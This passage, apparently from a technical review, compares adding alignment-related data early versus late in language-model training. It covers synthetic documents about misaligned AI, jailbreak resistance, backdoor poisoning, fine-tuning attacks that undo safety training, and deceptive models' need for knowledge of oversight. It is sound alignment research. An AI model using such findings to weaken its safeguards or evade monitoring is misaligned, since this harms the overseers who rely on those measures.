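| Gap between bad and good documents, article questions | From scratch | Midtraining only | Continued |
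|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.6 points | 61.2 points | 72.6 points |
| After post-training, no system prompt | 13.7 points | 20.4 points | 30.5 points |

By this measure, the continued-training design exaggerated the importance of the documents' content by 75% in base models and by more than 100% in assistants. The comparison can't show how far each kind of document moved a model relative to neutral text, which a developer would want to know when deciding whether to add good documents.

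The from-scratch models also saw their ordinary data in a different order from the untreated model, while the late models kept its order because they branched off from it. Every result comes from a single training run, and the published error bars show variation between prompts, so they can't establish that the 2-point difference between 13.2% and 15.2% would appear again. The opposite effects of bad documents, about 19 points apart after post-training, are much less likely to be due to chance.

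Tice and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on text filtered with a word list to remove most discussion of AI. Before post-training, it chose the misaligned action 31% of the time on the article questions, compared with 45% for the untreated model. After post-training, the gap without a system prompt was only about 4 points. They did not apply the filter late in training without also adding good documents, so there is no continued-training result for the filter alone.

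### Effects on general ability

The good documents slightly lowered general ability in every design. The table shows scores after post-training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and includes the tests with the largest differences.

| Test | Untreated | From scratch | Midtraining only | Continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven tests | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
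| ARC-Easy, school science | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

On average, scores fell half as much with late insertion as with from-scratch training, but they fell more with late insertion on MMLU and more with from-scratch training on ARC-Easy and PIQA. Tice and colleagues suspect that the new data order contributed to the from-scratch losses. In line with this, the from-scratch model with bad documents also had a lower average than its late counterparts (0.46, compared with 0.48 and 0.49). It would take repeated runs to tell whether the documents reduce ability at all.

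### Further training

Tice and colleagues also continued training their finished assistants on about 729M tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Misalignment stayed close to its level at the end of post-training. They say this held regardless of the pretraining mixture, but they do not compare early and late insertion.

In a harsher test with worse results, the team fine-tuned four from-scratch models, including the ones with good and bad documents, on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. All four gave badly misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and no pretraining mixture was consistently better than the others. The test didn't include the late models, so it can't show whether the starting point matters.

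### The same comments, early or late

A later study, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), compares the designs with a matched dose and also tests further training. It uses a constitution of 35 principles, such as respecting people's choices and persuading them only by legitimate means. An open language model wrote short first-person comments on web documents, as an assistant with those values might. The comments average 53 tokens and appear at random points inside about 10% of the documents. In the larger of two experiments, which trained 3B-parameter models on 500B tokens, the comments total about 2.7B tokens.

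One model was trained on the comments from the start, and another only in midtraining. Minder and colleagues gave the second model all the annotated documents again in midtraining but counted only the comments towards the training objective, so that both models learned from the same set of tokens. The second model's midtraining continued from a checkpoint taken just before the learning rate began its final decline, so the learning rate didn't need to be reset.

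Each annotated document took up a whole sequence, mostly filled with padding, so the late run's midtraining lasted about 73,000 steps instead of 25,000. Over its whole training, the late model had about 19% more weight updates than the early one, so its weaker results can't be due to too few updates. The late stage took 1,900 GPU-hours, compared with 6,300 for a full run.

#### Better values early, equal resistance to jailbreaks late

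All the models received the same post-training before the tests. One test consists of moral dilemmas that the comments don't address. In one, an AI discovers that a trial of a life-saving drug used fabricated results, and must either report this or conceal it so patients can keep getting the drug. Other tests measure agreement with the constitution and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests.

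| Test | Early model's advantage, 1.7B parameters and 100B tokens | Early model's advantage, 3B parameters and 500B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices in moral dilemmas | About 4 points | 19 points |
| Hard questions about the constitution | About 7 points | 14 points |
| Jailbreak resistance | None or slightly negative | None or slightly negative |

In the larger experiment, early comments lowered the rate of risky choices by 18 points compared with an untreated model. The late model's rate was 19 points higher than the early model's, so it reproduced effectively none of the improvement (about −6%). On jailbreaks, the late model reproduced all of the improvement or more. Comparing the same two models would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about continued training, depending on the test.

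The smaller experiment alone gave little reason to prefer an early start for the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues conclude that the advantage of starting early grows with the training budget. But the larger experiment also had about five times as many annotated documents, which may explain the growth. They trained one model per condition at each size.

The standard post-training in this study used 300,000 conversations with answers written in the same voice as the comments. When Minder and colleagues kept the original answers instead, as ordinary post-training would, the advantage on dilemmas did not appear. The comments seem to have given the model a character that post-training could draw on only if the conversations resembled it.

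These results contradict those of Tice and colleagues less than they first seem to. Minder and colleagues tested finished assistants. In both studies, a model given good text only in midtraining did worse as an assistant than one that had seen it from the start. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding documents late had its biggest effects on base models, on questions closely matched to the documents. That study also included a continued run after midtraining, which the later study did not.

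#### Early comments after chemistry training

Minder and colleagues then trained the finished assistants on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. Every model did worse on the constitution and the dilemmas, but the ones with early comments kept their lead. Early comments gave no clear protection against jailbreaks. Success rates for direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to 20–60%, depending on the model.

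Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training reversed most of the losses in all the models. Adding the documents earlier made some effects last longer, but this small amount of replay improved jailbreak resistance more than starting earlier did.

### Late documents in larger models

Other follow-up work has focused on adding such documents late. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applies the idea to compassion for animals and compares documents with question-and-answer pairs on similar subjects. Anthropic has proposed model spec midtraining, in which a model trains on documents explaining its intended rules and the reasons for them before it is fine-tuned on demonstrations of the behaviour.

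OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on about 340M tokens of good documents, another on the same amount of bad ones, and a third on neither. It then gave all three reasoning post-training, mainly in mathematics and coding, but left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the documents' effect.

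On the original two-choice questions, the models ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller than in the 6.9B models. The effect mostly disappeared on tests that looked less like the documents. In realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad documents usually had similar scores, both at or above that of the model trained without documents. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

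OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more prominent to a model, so that it learns good behaviour more easily. This resembles the from-scratch result for bad documents in *Alignment Pretraining*. The extra training itself could also be the cause, since no copy of the model was trained on 340M tokens of neutral text. OpenAI chose midtraining because it is easier to try than a change to pretraining, and suggests that the effects of documents added earlier might survive reinforcement learning better.

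Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, included the missing kind of control, a model trained on an equal number of tokens of unrelated text. They midtrained existing base models of up to 110B parameters on up to 1B tokens. In their main experiment, the model assigns ships to trade routes and can either follow a charter of seven rules or choose whichever ship brings the most profit. One set of synthetic documents describes assistants that follow the charter, and another describes assistants that pursue profit.

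After midtraining the largest model on 190M tokens about the charter, the researchers fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, both versions described and endorsed the charter about equally often, so asking them about their values would not have revealed the difference.

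Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. Fine-tuning covered five of the charter's rules. On the other two, the largest model complied 53% of the time after midtraining on the charter and 19% after midtraining on unrelated text. In a 27B model, the rates were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed the two rules being applied with ones that only described compliance. The comparison with unrelated text is good evidence that late documents can change behaviour beyond the effect of extra training alone.

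The study didn't train a model from scratch, so it can't show whether a model trained on the charter throughout pretraining would have withstood the 164 conflicting examples. Training a new 110B model to test this would be extremely expensive. A smaller experiment could fine-tune the 6.9B models that Tice and colleagues released, both from-scratch and continued, on the same small set of examples that contradict the good documents.

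## Why the two designs disagree

Continued training had a weaker effect than training from scratch in the 2023 human-feedback study. It had a stronger effect in the base models that Tice and colleagues trained on documents about AI, and after post-training the bad documents had opposite effects in the two designs. Possible reasons for the disagreement are the number of treated tokens, the greater influence of recent text, what the checkpoint had already learned, the training schedule and the choice of test. Several of these can act at once, so the most useful experiments are those where two explanations predict different results.

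### Dose

If the number of treated tokens determines the effect, a continued run should do worse than a run from scratch because it has fewer of them, and a shorter continued run should do worse still. This fits the results of Korbak and colleagues, whose run with a tenth of the feedback did worse than their run with half of it. It also fits those of Rathi and Radford, whose filter worked less well when they switched it on late.

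The documents about AI do not fit. The continued model with good documents read 0.5B synthetic tokens, the from-scratch model read 5.5B, and the continued model chose the misaligned action far less often before post-training. A dose explanation can account for part of this if the effect levels off. Suppose that

effect = maximum × (1 − exp(−dose ÷ d))

where d is the dose that produces 63% of the maximum. If d is 0.1B tokens, a dose of 0.5B gives 99% of the maximum and a dose of 5.5B gives practically all of it. The two designs would then tie. But on a curve that only rises and flattens, the smaller dose can never win, so something else must explain the overshoot.

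Experiments with equal doses are a stricter test, because if only dose mattered, the early and late models would perform the same. Minder and colleagues trained their early and late models on the same comments, and the early one made better choices in moral dilemmas. But when Glarou and Jaggi gave their models equal numbers of suppression steps, starting late gave more protection. The experiments with different numbers of leaked test questions showed that dose clearly matters within a design, but matching doses does not make the two designs agree.

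### Recency and weight decay

Another possibility is that text near the end of training has more influence on the finished model than earlier text. Part of the reason could be weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Bordt and colleagues work out its effect for AdamW, a widely used optimizer. At step t, AdamW first shrinks the weights θ and then adds an update:

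θₜ = (1 − γₜλ) θₜ₋₁ − γₜgₜ

Here γ is the learning rate, λ is the weight-decay setting, and g is the gradient after AdamW has rescaled it. The update made at step s therefore shrinks by a factor of (1 − γλ) at every later step. By the final step T, the fraction left is

w(s, T) = (1 − γₛ₊₁λ) × (1 − γₛ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ)

and the finished weights are the starting weights times w(0, T), minus the sum of every γₛgₛ times its own w(s, T).

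With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the existing weights by 0.99997. About 74% of an update remains after 10,000 steps and about 5% after 100,000. The half-life is roughly 23,000 steps, or 97B tokens at 4.2M tokens a batch.

Real schedules change the learning rate, which affects both the initial size of an update and how fast it decays. The table applies the formula to the settings that O'Brien and colleagues published for their biology models, with 119,209 steps of pretraining and 11,921 of midtraining. They list the optimizer only as Adam, so the calculation assumes that weight decay works as it does in AdamW. The last column is the learning rate multiplied by the fraction left, scaled so that the peak of midtraining is 1.

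| Time of the update | Learning rate | Fraction left at the end | Relative contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, just after warmup | 0.0003 | 13% | 0.16 |
| Pretraining, halfway | 0.000156 | 57% | 0.35 |
| Pretraining, last step | 0.000012 | 84% | 0.04 |
| Midtraining, peak | 0.0003 | 84% | 1.00 |
| Midtraining, halfway | 0.00015 | 97% | 0.58 |

Text seen later in training doesn't always contribute more. The last batch of pretraining contributes the least of the five batches because the learning rate has almost reached its minimum. Shortly afterwards, when midtraining has raised the rate again, a batch contributes 25 times as much.

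Recency helps explain why a small dose in midtraining, or in a continued run with a raised learning rate, can change a base model so much. It doesn't explain why models trained on the documents throughout differ from models trained on them only in midtraining. Both were trained on the same synthetic documents in midtraining, so recency alone would give them similar scores. But with bad documents, their misalignment rates before post-training differed by 16 percentage points.

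#### What Bordt and colleagues infer from decay

Bordt and colleagues use the formula, which needs only the learning-rate schedule and the weight decay, to estimate forgetting in training runs they could not repeat. In their 124M-parameter model, even the random starting weights still contribute at the end of training. In OLMo-7B, the updates from the first 40% of training decay to about zero. In Llama 3 405B, the updates from the first 10% do the same if its weight decay was 0.1. They conclude that these two models have probably forgotten the examples from those periods.

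To test the link between weight decay and forgetting, the paper continued training the small model, which had already trained on 144 copies of the test questions, with four different weight-decay settings. Stronger decay made the model forget sooner, and the time scales ranged from about 120 steps to 62,500. In all four cases, the advantage on the leaked questions shrank faster than the formula predicts for the weights. The paper therefore proposes that a model forgets examples at least as fast as its weights decay, and it calls applying this to large models a heuristic.

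The formula tracks an update's direct contribution, not the behaviour it produced. A model can lose a behaviour while much of the original update remains, because later updates move the same weights in other directions. Forgetting also occurred without weight decay.

A behaviour can also outlast the update that started it. Bordt and colleagues point out that early data still affect later training after their direct contribution has gone. An early update changes the model's predictions, which determine the next gradient. Later text may also reinforce the same behaviour. A model that learns English grammar in the first tenth of training doesn't lose it when those updates decay, because nearly every later document reinforces it.

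Shrinkage may not even change the model's answer. Suppose a fact puts the right answer to a two-option question 2 points above the wrong one in score, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. If that margin shrinks to 5% of its size, the probability falls to 52%, but the right answer still ranks first. A test of the model's probabilities would find a large loss that an accuracy test would miss.

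#### Evidence for and against recency

Bordt and Pawelczyk found direct evidence for recency in one of their ten simultaneous experiments. They watermarked some training text by adding faint random noise to the model's internal representation of it. To detect a watermark, they calculated the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the clean text's representation and measured how closely the gradient matched the noise. At a 1% false positive rate, they detected more of the watermarks from late in training than from early on.

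The contamination experiments give recency only partial support. Early copies of test questions affected the final score least, as expected, but copies spread over the run usually affected it more than a late burst did. Spacing seems to help a model retain text, an effect the decay formula leaves out. The late-filtering result goes against recency more clearly. A filter covering the last 60% of training should have been nearly as good as one covering all of it, but Rathi and Radford found it about ten times less effective by their compute measure.

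### What the checkpoint has already learned

A continued run starts with a trained model. Further training can add a fact or a habit, but leaving a subject out of the new text does not directly remove what the model already learned about it.

Most additions in the earlier studies affected the model after very little training. Four batches of poisoned text gave Pythia a backdoor, and 100 steps of training on data that included school mathematics greatly improved OLMo's accuracy on easy problems. Omissions had much less effect. Bordt and Pawelczyk found no significant change from withholding a set of passages for 100 steps.

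According to the decay calculation, all of midtraining shrinks the updates from pretraining by only about 16% in O'Brien and colleagues' setup. Filtering only at that stage would therefore remove hazardous knowledge only if new updates overwrote it, and nothing in the filtered text targets that knowledge.

Even training that targets the knowledge may leave it in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who describe fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that are still present and easy to revive. The circuit-broken biology model fits this description, since training on Wikipedia restored its scores. However, Glarou and Jaggi found that late suppression was more durable than early suppression, so an active late intervention need not be shallow.

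Contamination is the main counterexample. OLMo-1B gained an advantage from training on four copies of each test question, but lost nearly all of it after a short period of ordinary training. Ordinary text rarely repeats a test question. Hazardous facts probably last longer because they appear in many documents and text on related subjects may reinforce them.

*Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a general account of when continued training damages earlier learning. It tracks a model's loss on its original type of text while the model trains on a new type. The loss can rise throughout, rise and then partly recover, or rise and eventually fall below its starting value. Full recovery is possible if the original pretraining was short or if the two types of text are similar. If the original pretraining was long enough and the new text is different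 enough, the loss cannot fall below its starting value, however long the continued run lasts.

Filtered web text differs little from unfiltered web text, so filtering late in training should cause little general forgetting. The model is then likely to keep its hazardous abilities as well as its useful ones. This is an inference, since the study measures average loss on the original text and not loss on one small subject.

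The asymmetry also does not fully explain some additions, because text introduced late can evidently teach a model one habit but not another. In the larger experiment by Minder and colleagues, comments added late made the model as resistant to jailbreaks as comments added early, but produced none of the improvement on moral dilemmas.

### Knowledge and propensities

The disadvantage of filtering late depends on how much filtering from scratch would have helped. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering from scratch builds lasting safeguards against unwanted knowledge but not against unwanted propensities. They define knowledge as precise facts that a model can learn only from a small subset of its training documents. Propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to attempt harmful requests, require only a certain style of response.

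O'Brien and colleagues offered this to reconcile conflicting results. Their own models, trained on data filtered for biology, resisted long fine-tuning attacks. Lee and colleagues (2025) had reached similar conclusions with distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, in models of up to 500M parameters. But Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues had found that removing toxic or harmful text could make a model less safe, perhaps because a model sometimes has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues accept this for propensities but not for knowledge, because a model doesn't need to know how to modify a virus to refrain from explaining it.

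If they are right, how much benefit is lost by filtering late depends on the target. A late filter misses most of the benefit when the target is a precise fact, because the checkpoint has already been trained on the documents that matter. Less is lost when the target is a propensity, since even filtering from scratch has little lasting benefit there.

Their test on the 1.7B-parameter models from Maini and colleagues supports the hypothesis, since filtering barely slowed attacks aimed at compliance. But those models were smaller than the biology models and, unlike them, had been instruction-tuned. The attacks also differed. The compliance attack trained a model on harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested it on more requests of the same kind. The biology attack trained a model on papers and tested it on exam questions, so the model had to extract facts from one format and use them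 in another, which could explain some of the difference in durability.

Two earlier results count against a strict version of the hypothesis. Korbak and colleagues filtered for toxicity, which is a propensity by this definition. The filtered models wrote much less toxic text and resisted adversarial prompts well. But they did not attack the models with fine-tuning, so the result shows that filtering can reduce a propensity, not that the reduction lasts.

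Tice and colleagues filtered out discussion of AI, which also lowered the rate of misaligned choices before post-training, including from 40% to 22% on the textbook questions. These choices look like a propensity too. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on the article questions mostly closed after post-training, as O'Brien and colleagues would expect. But the filter may also have worked by removing knowledge, since Tice and colleagues say the filtered model probably didn't know the considerations behind deceptive behaviour.

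That possibility shows how hard it is to separate the two categories. A model that tries to deceive its overseers needs both an inclination to do so and some knowledge of how they monitor it. Tice and colleagues suggest that filtering could still help limit that knowledge, for instance by removing detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning.

The number of documents that teach something may matter more than whether it counts as knowledge. The gibberish backdoor in the poisoning experiments is a behaviour that requires no expertise, but it came entirely from a few hundred documents, so a filter that caught them all would have prevented it. Toxicity comes from a vast number of documents, and a model can also piece it together from milder text. A fair test would compare filters for rare and common propensities, and for rare and common facts, in models of the same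 size under the same attack.

### Learning rates, midtraining and new tokens

A continued run can also differ because of how it trains the model, whatever the text contains. Restarting from a finished checkpoint usually means raising the learning rate again, which is called re-warming. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* reports that a higher peak rate in the continued run lowers the loss on new text faster and raises the loss on old text. The same documents can therefore have a small or large effect depending on a setting that has no counterpart in the from-scratch run. Souly and colleagues also found that their backdoor required fewer poisoned examples when the learning rate was higher.

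#### The start of a continued run

Restarting training can temporarily disrupt the model. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, training loss jumps at the start of fine-tuning and then falls below its original level. Higher learning rates cause a larger jump but a lower final loss. The model seems to need some minimum number of steps to recover, so a very short continued run could end before it fully recovers.

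Replay may help by making the new text more like the old, or by lengthening the run and giving the model more time to recover. The paper doesn't establish which of these matters, or whether the jump does lasting harm. This uncertainty affects the continued runs by Tice and colleagues, which lasted about 240 steps and were half replay.

Re-warming doesn't always destabilize training. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) uses a training method that holds the overall size of the weights fixed and updates only their direction. When the researchers resumed a 150M-parameter model and re-warmed it, the loss and the size of the gradients stayed stable, so some of the instability in other continued runs may come from the optimizer rather than from restarting itself. The experiment tested only stability in a small model, not whether early and late data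 have the same effect.

Larger continued runs involve the same choices. *Thomson* (2026), which continued the pretraining of existing models at two sizes, tried several peak learning rates in short pilot runs and kept the one with the lowest stable training loss. It then lowered the rate in proportion to 1 ÷ √t, where t is the step number, and brought it down to its minimum over the last 20% of the run. Unlike a cosine schedule, the main part of this schedule doesn't depend on the planned length of the run.

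The *Thomson* models lost some of their ability to handle long documents during continued pretraining, and the developers had to restore it afterwards. Without an untreated control, a safety researcher could mistake a loss like this for an effect of the new data.

#### The state of the checkpoint

Two checkpoints with similar scores may respond differently to further training. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* argues that models pretrained without learning rate decay do better after supervised fine-tuning. It cites a theoretical analysis in which decay moves a model into a narrow valley of the loss, where it may be harder to adapt.

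The *K2-V2* (2025) developers ended pretraining of their open language model with the learning rate above zero because midtraining would follow. They had noticed that the overall size of the weights stopped changing once the rate fell below 0.0000015. They suspect that the updates had become too small for the precision of the arithmetic, and that learning may have stopped. If so, documents placed in those last steps would have had almost no effect, despite being the most recent text in the run.

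#### How much the schedule explains

The settings in the 2023 study allow a rough test of whether lower learning rates caused the shortfall in the continued runs. If they did, the tasks with the largest cuts in learning rate should have the largest gaps. For conditional training, the longer continued run used an eighth of the from-scratch learning rate on Python style and a fifth on personal information. On toxicity, the two designs were tuned separately but ended up with the same learning rate and batch size. Korbak and colleagues report a significant gap for toxicity and personal information but don't claim one for Python style. A lower peak rate therefore can't be the main cause of the toxicity gap, although the reset itself could still contribute.

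Early and late starts gave different results even in two studies that did not reset the learning rate. Rathi and Radford switched their filter on in the middle of an ordinary schedule, and Minder and colleagues branched off before the final decline in the learning rate.

Interventions that add tokens to the vocabulary are also at a disadvantage in continued training. In the 2023 continued runs, the setback from adding control tokens lasted for about the first 100M tokens of training, a third of the shorter run. The models trained by Sam and colleagues also did better with an early start in most tests that relied on a special harmfulness tag, but often not in tests that ignored it. New tokens can't explain the results for late filters or ordinary synthetic documents, which don't add any.

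### The choice of test

Models trained under the two designs can get the same score before post-training but different scores after it, under red-teaming or after further fine-tuning. One reason is that models scoring near 0% or 100% can still differ in how firmly they hold a behaviour.

Two hypothetical models refuse harmful requests with probabilities of 99% and 99.99%. Given 250 requests, the first would comply with two or three and the second probably with none, so a researcher could easily call them equal. The difference is clearer in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of refusing to the probability of complying, which is 4.6 for the first model and 9.2 for the second. If fine-tuning lowers both log-odds by 5, the first model refuses only 40% of the time, while the second still refuses 99% of the time.

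In several results, models that performed similarly at first diverged after further training. Circuit breaking matched from-scratch filtering on the standard biology tests but failed much sooner under a fine-tuning attack. The safety-pretrained models of Maini and colleagues outperformed the ordinary model only after mathematics training. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, models with equal loss on music text forgot it at different rates, depending on when it first appeared in their training.

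Tests also disagree for reasons other than floor effects. With good documents, the continued model of Tice and colleagues was ahead of the from-scratch model before post-training and slightly behind it afterwards. Post-training also reversed the effect of bad documents in the from-scratch model relative to the untreated one. A difference in a single behaviour that was hidden by a floor effect would not produce that reversal. The base-model test measured which action the model predicted an AI would take, and post-training changed how that prediction affected the model's answers as an assistant.

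The results don't always change with the test. In the 2023 study, the from-scratch models for toxicity and personal information beat the continued ones both without a prompt and under adversarial prompts. The choice of test determines which differences a researcher sees but can't cause a difference in the weights, so it complements the other four explanations.

In the table, "support" means that a study's results matched an explanation's prediction, "conflict" means that they did not, and "mixed" means that some results matched and others did not.

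| Study | Dose | Recency | Prior learning | Schedule | Choice of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Support | Conflict | Support | Mixed | Conflict |
| Bordt and colleagues | No test | Mixed | Conflict | No test | No test |
| O'Brien and colleagues | No test | No test | Support | No test | Support |
| Rathi and Radford | Support | Conflict | Support | Conflict | No test |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Conflict | Support | Support | No test | No test |
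| Souly and colleagues | No test | Support | Support | Support | Support |
| Sam and colleagues | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Support |
| Feng and colleagues | Conflict | Support | No test | No test | Support |
| Tice and colleagues | Conflict | Mixed | Support | Conflict | Support |
| Minder and colleagues | Conflict | Conflict | Mixed | Conflict | Support |
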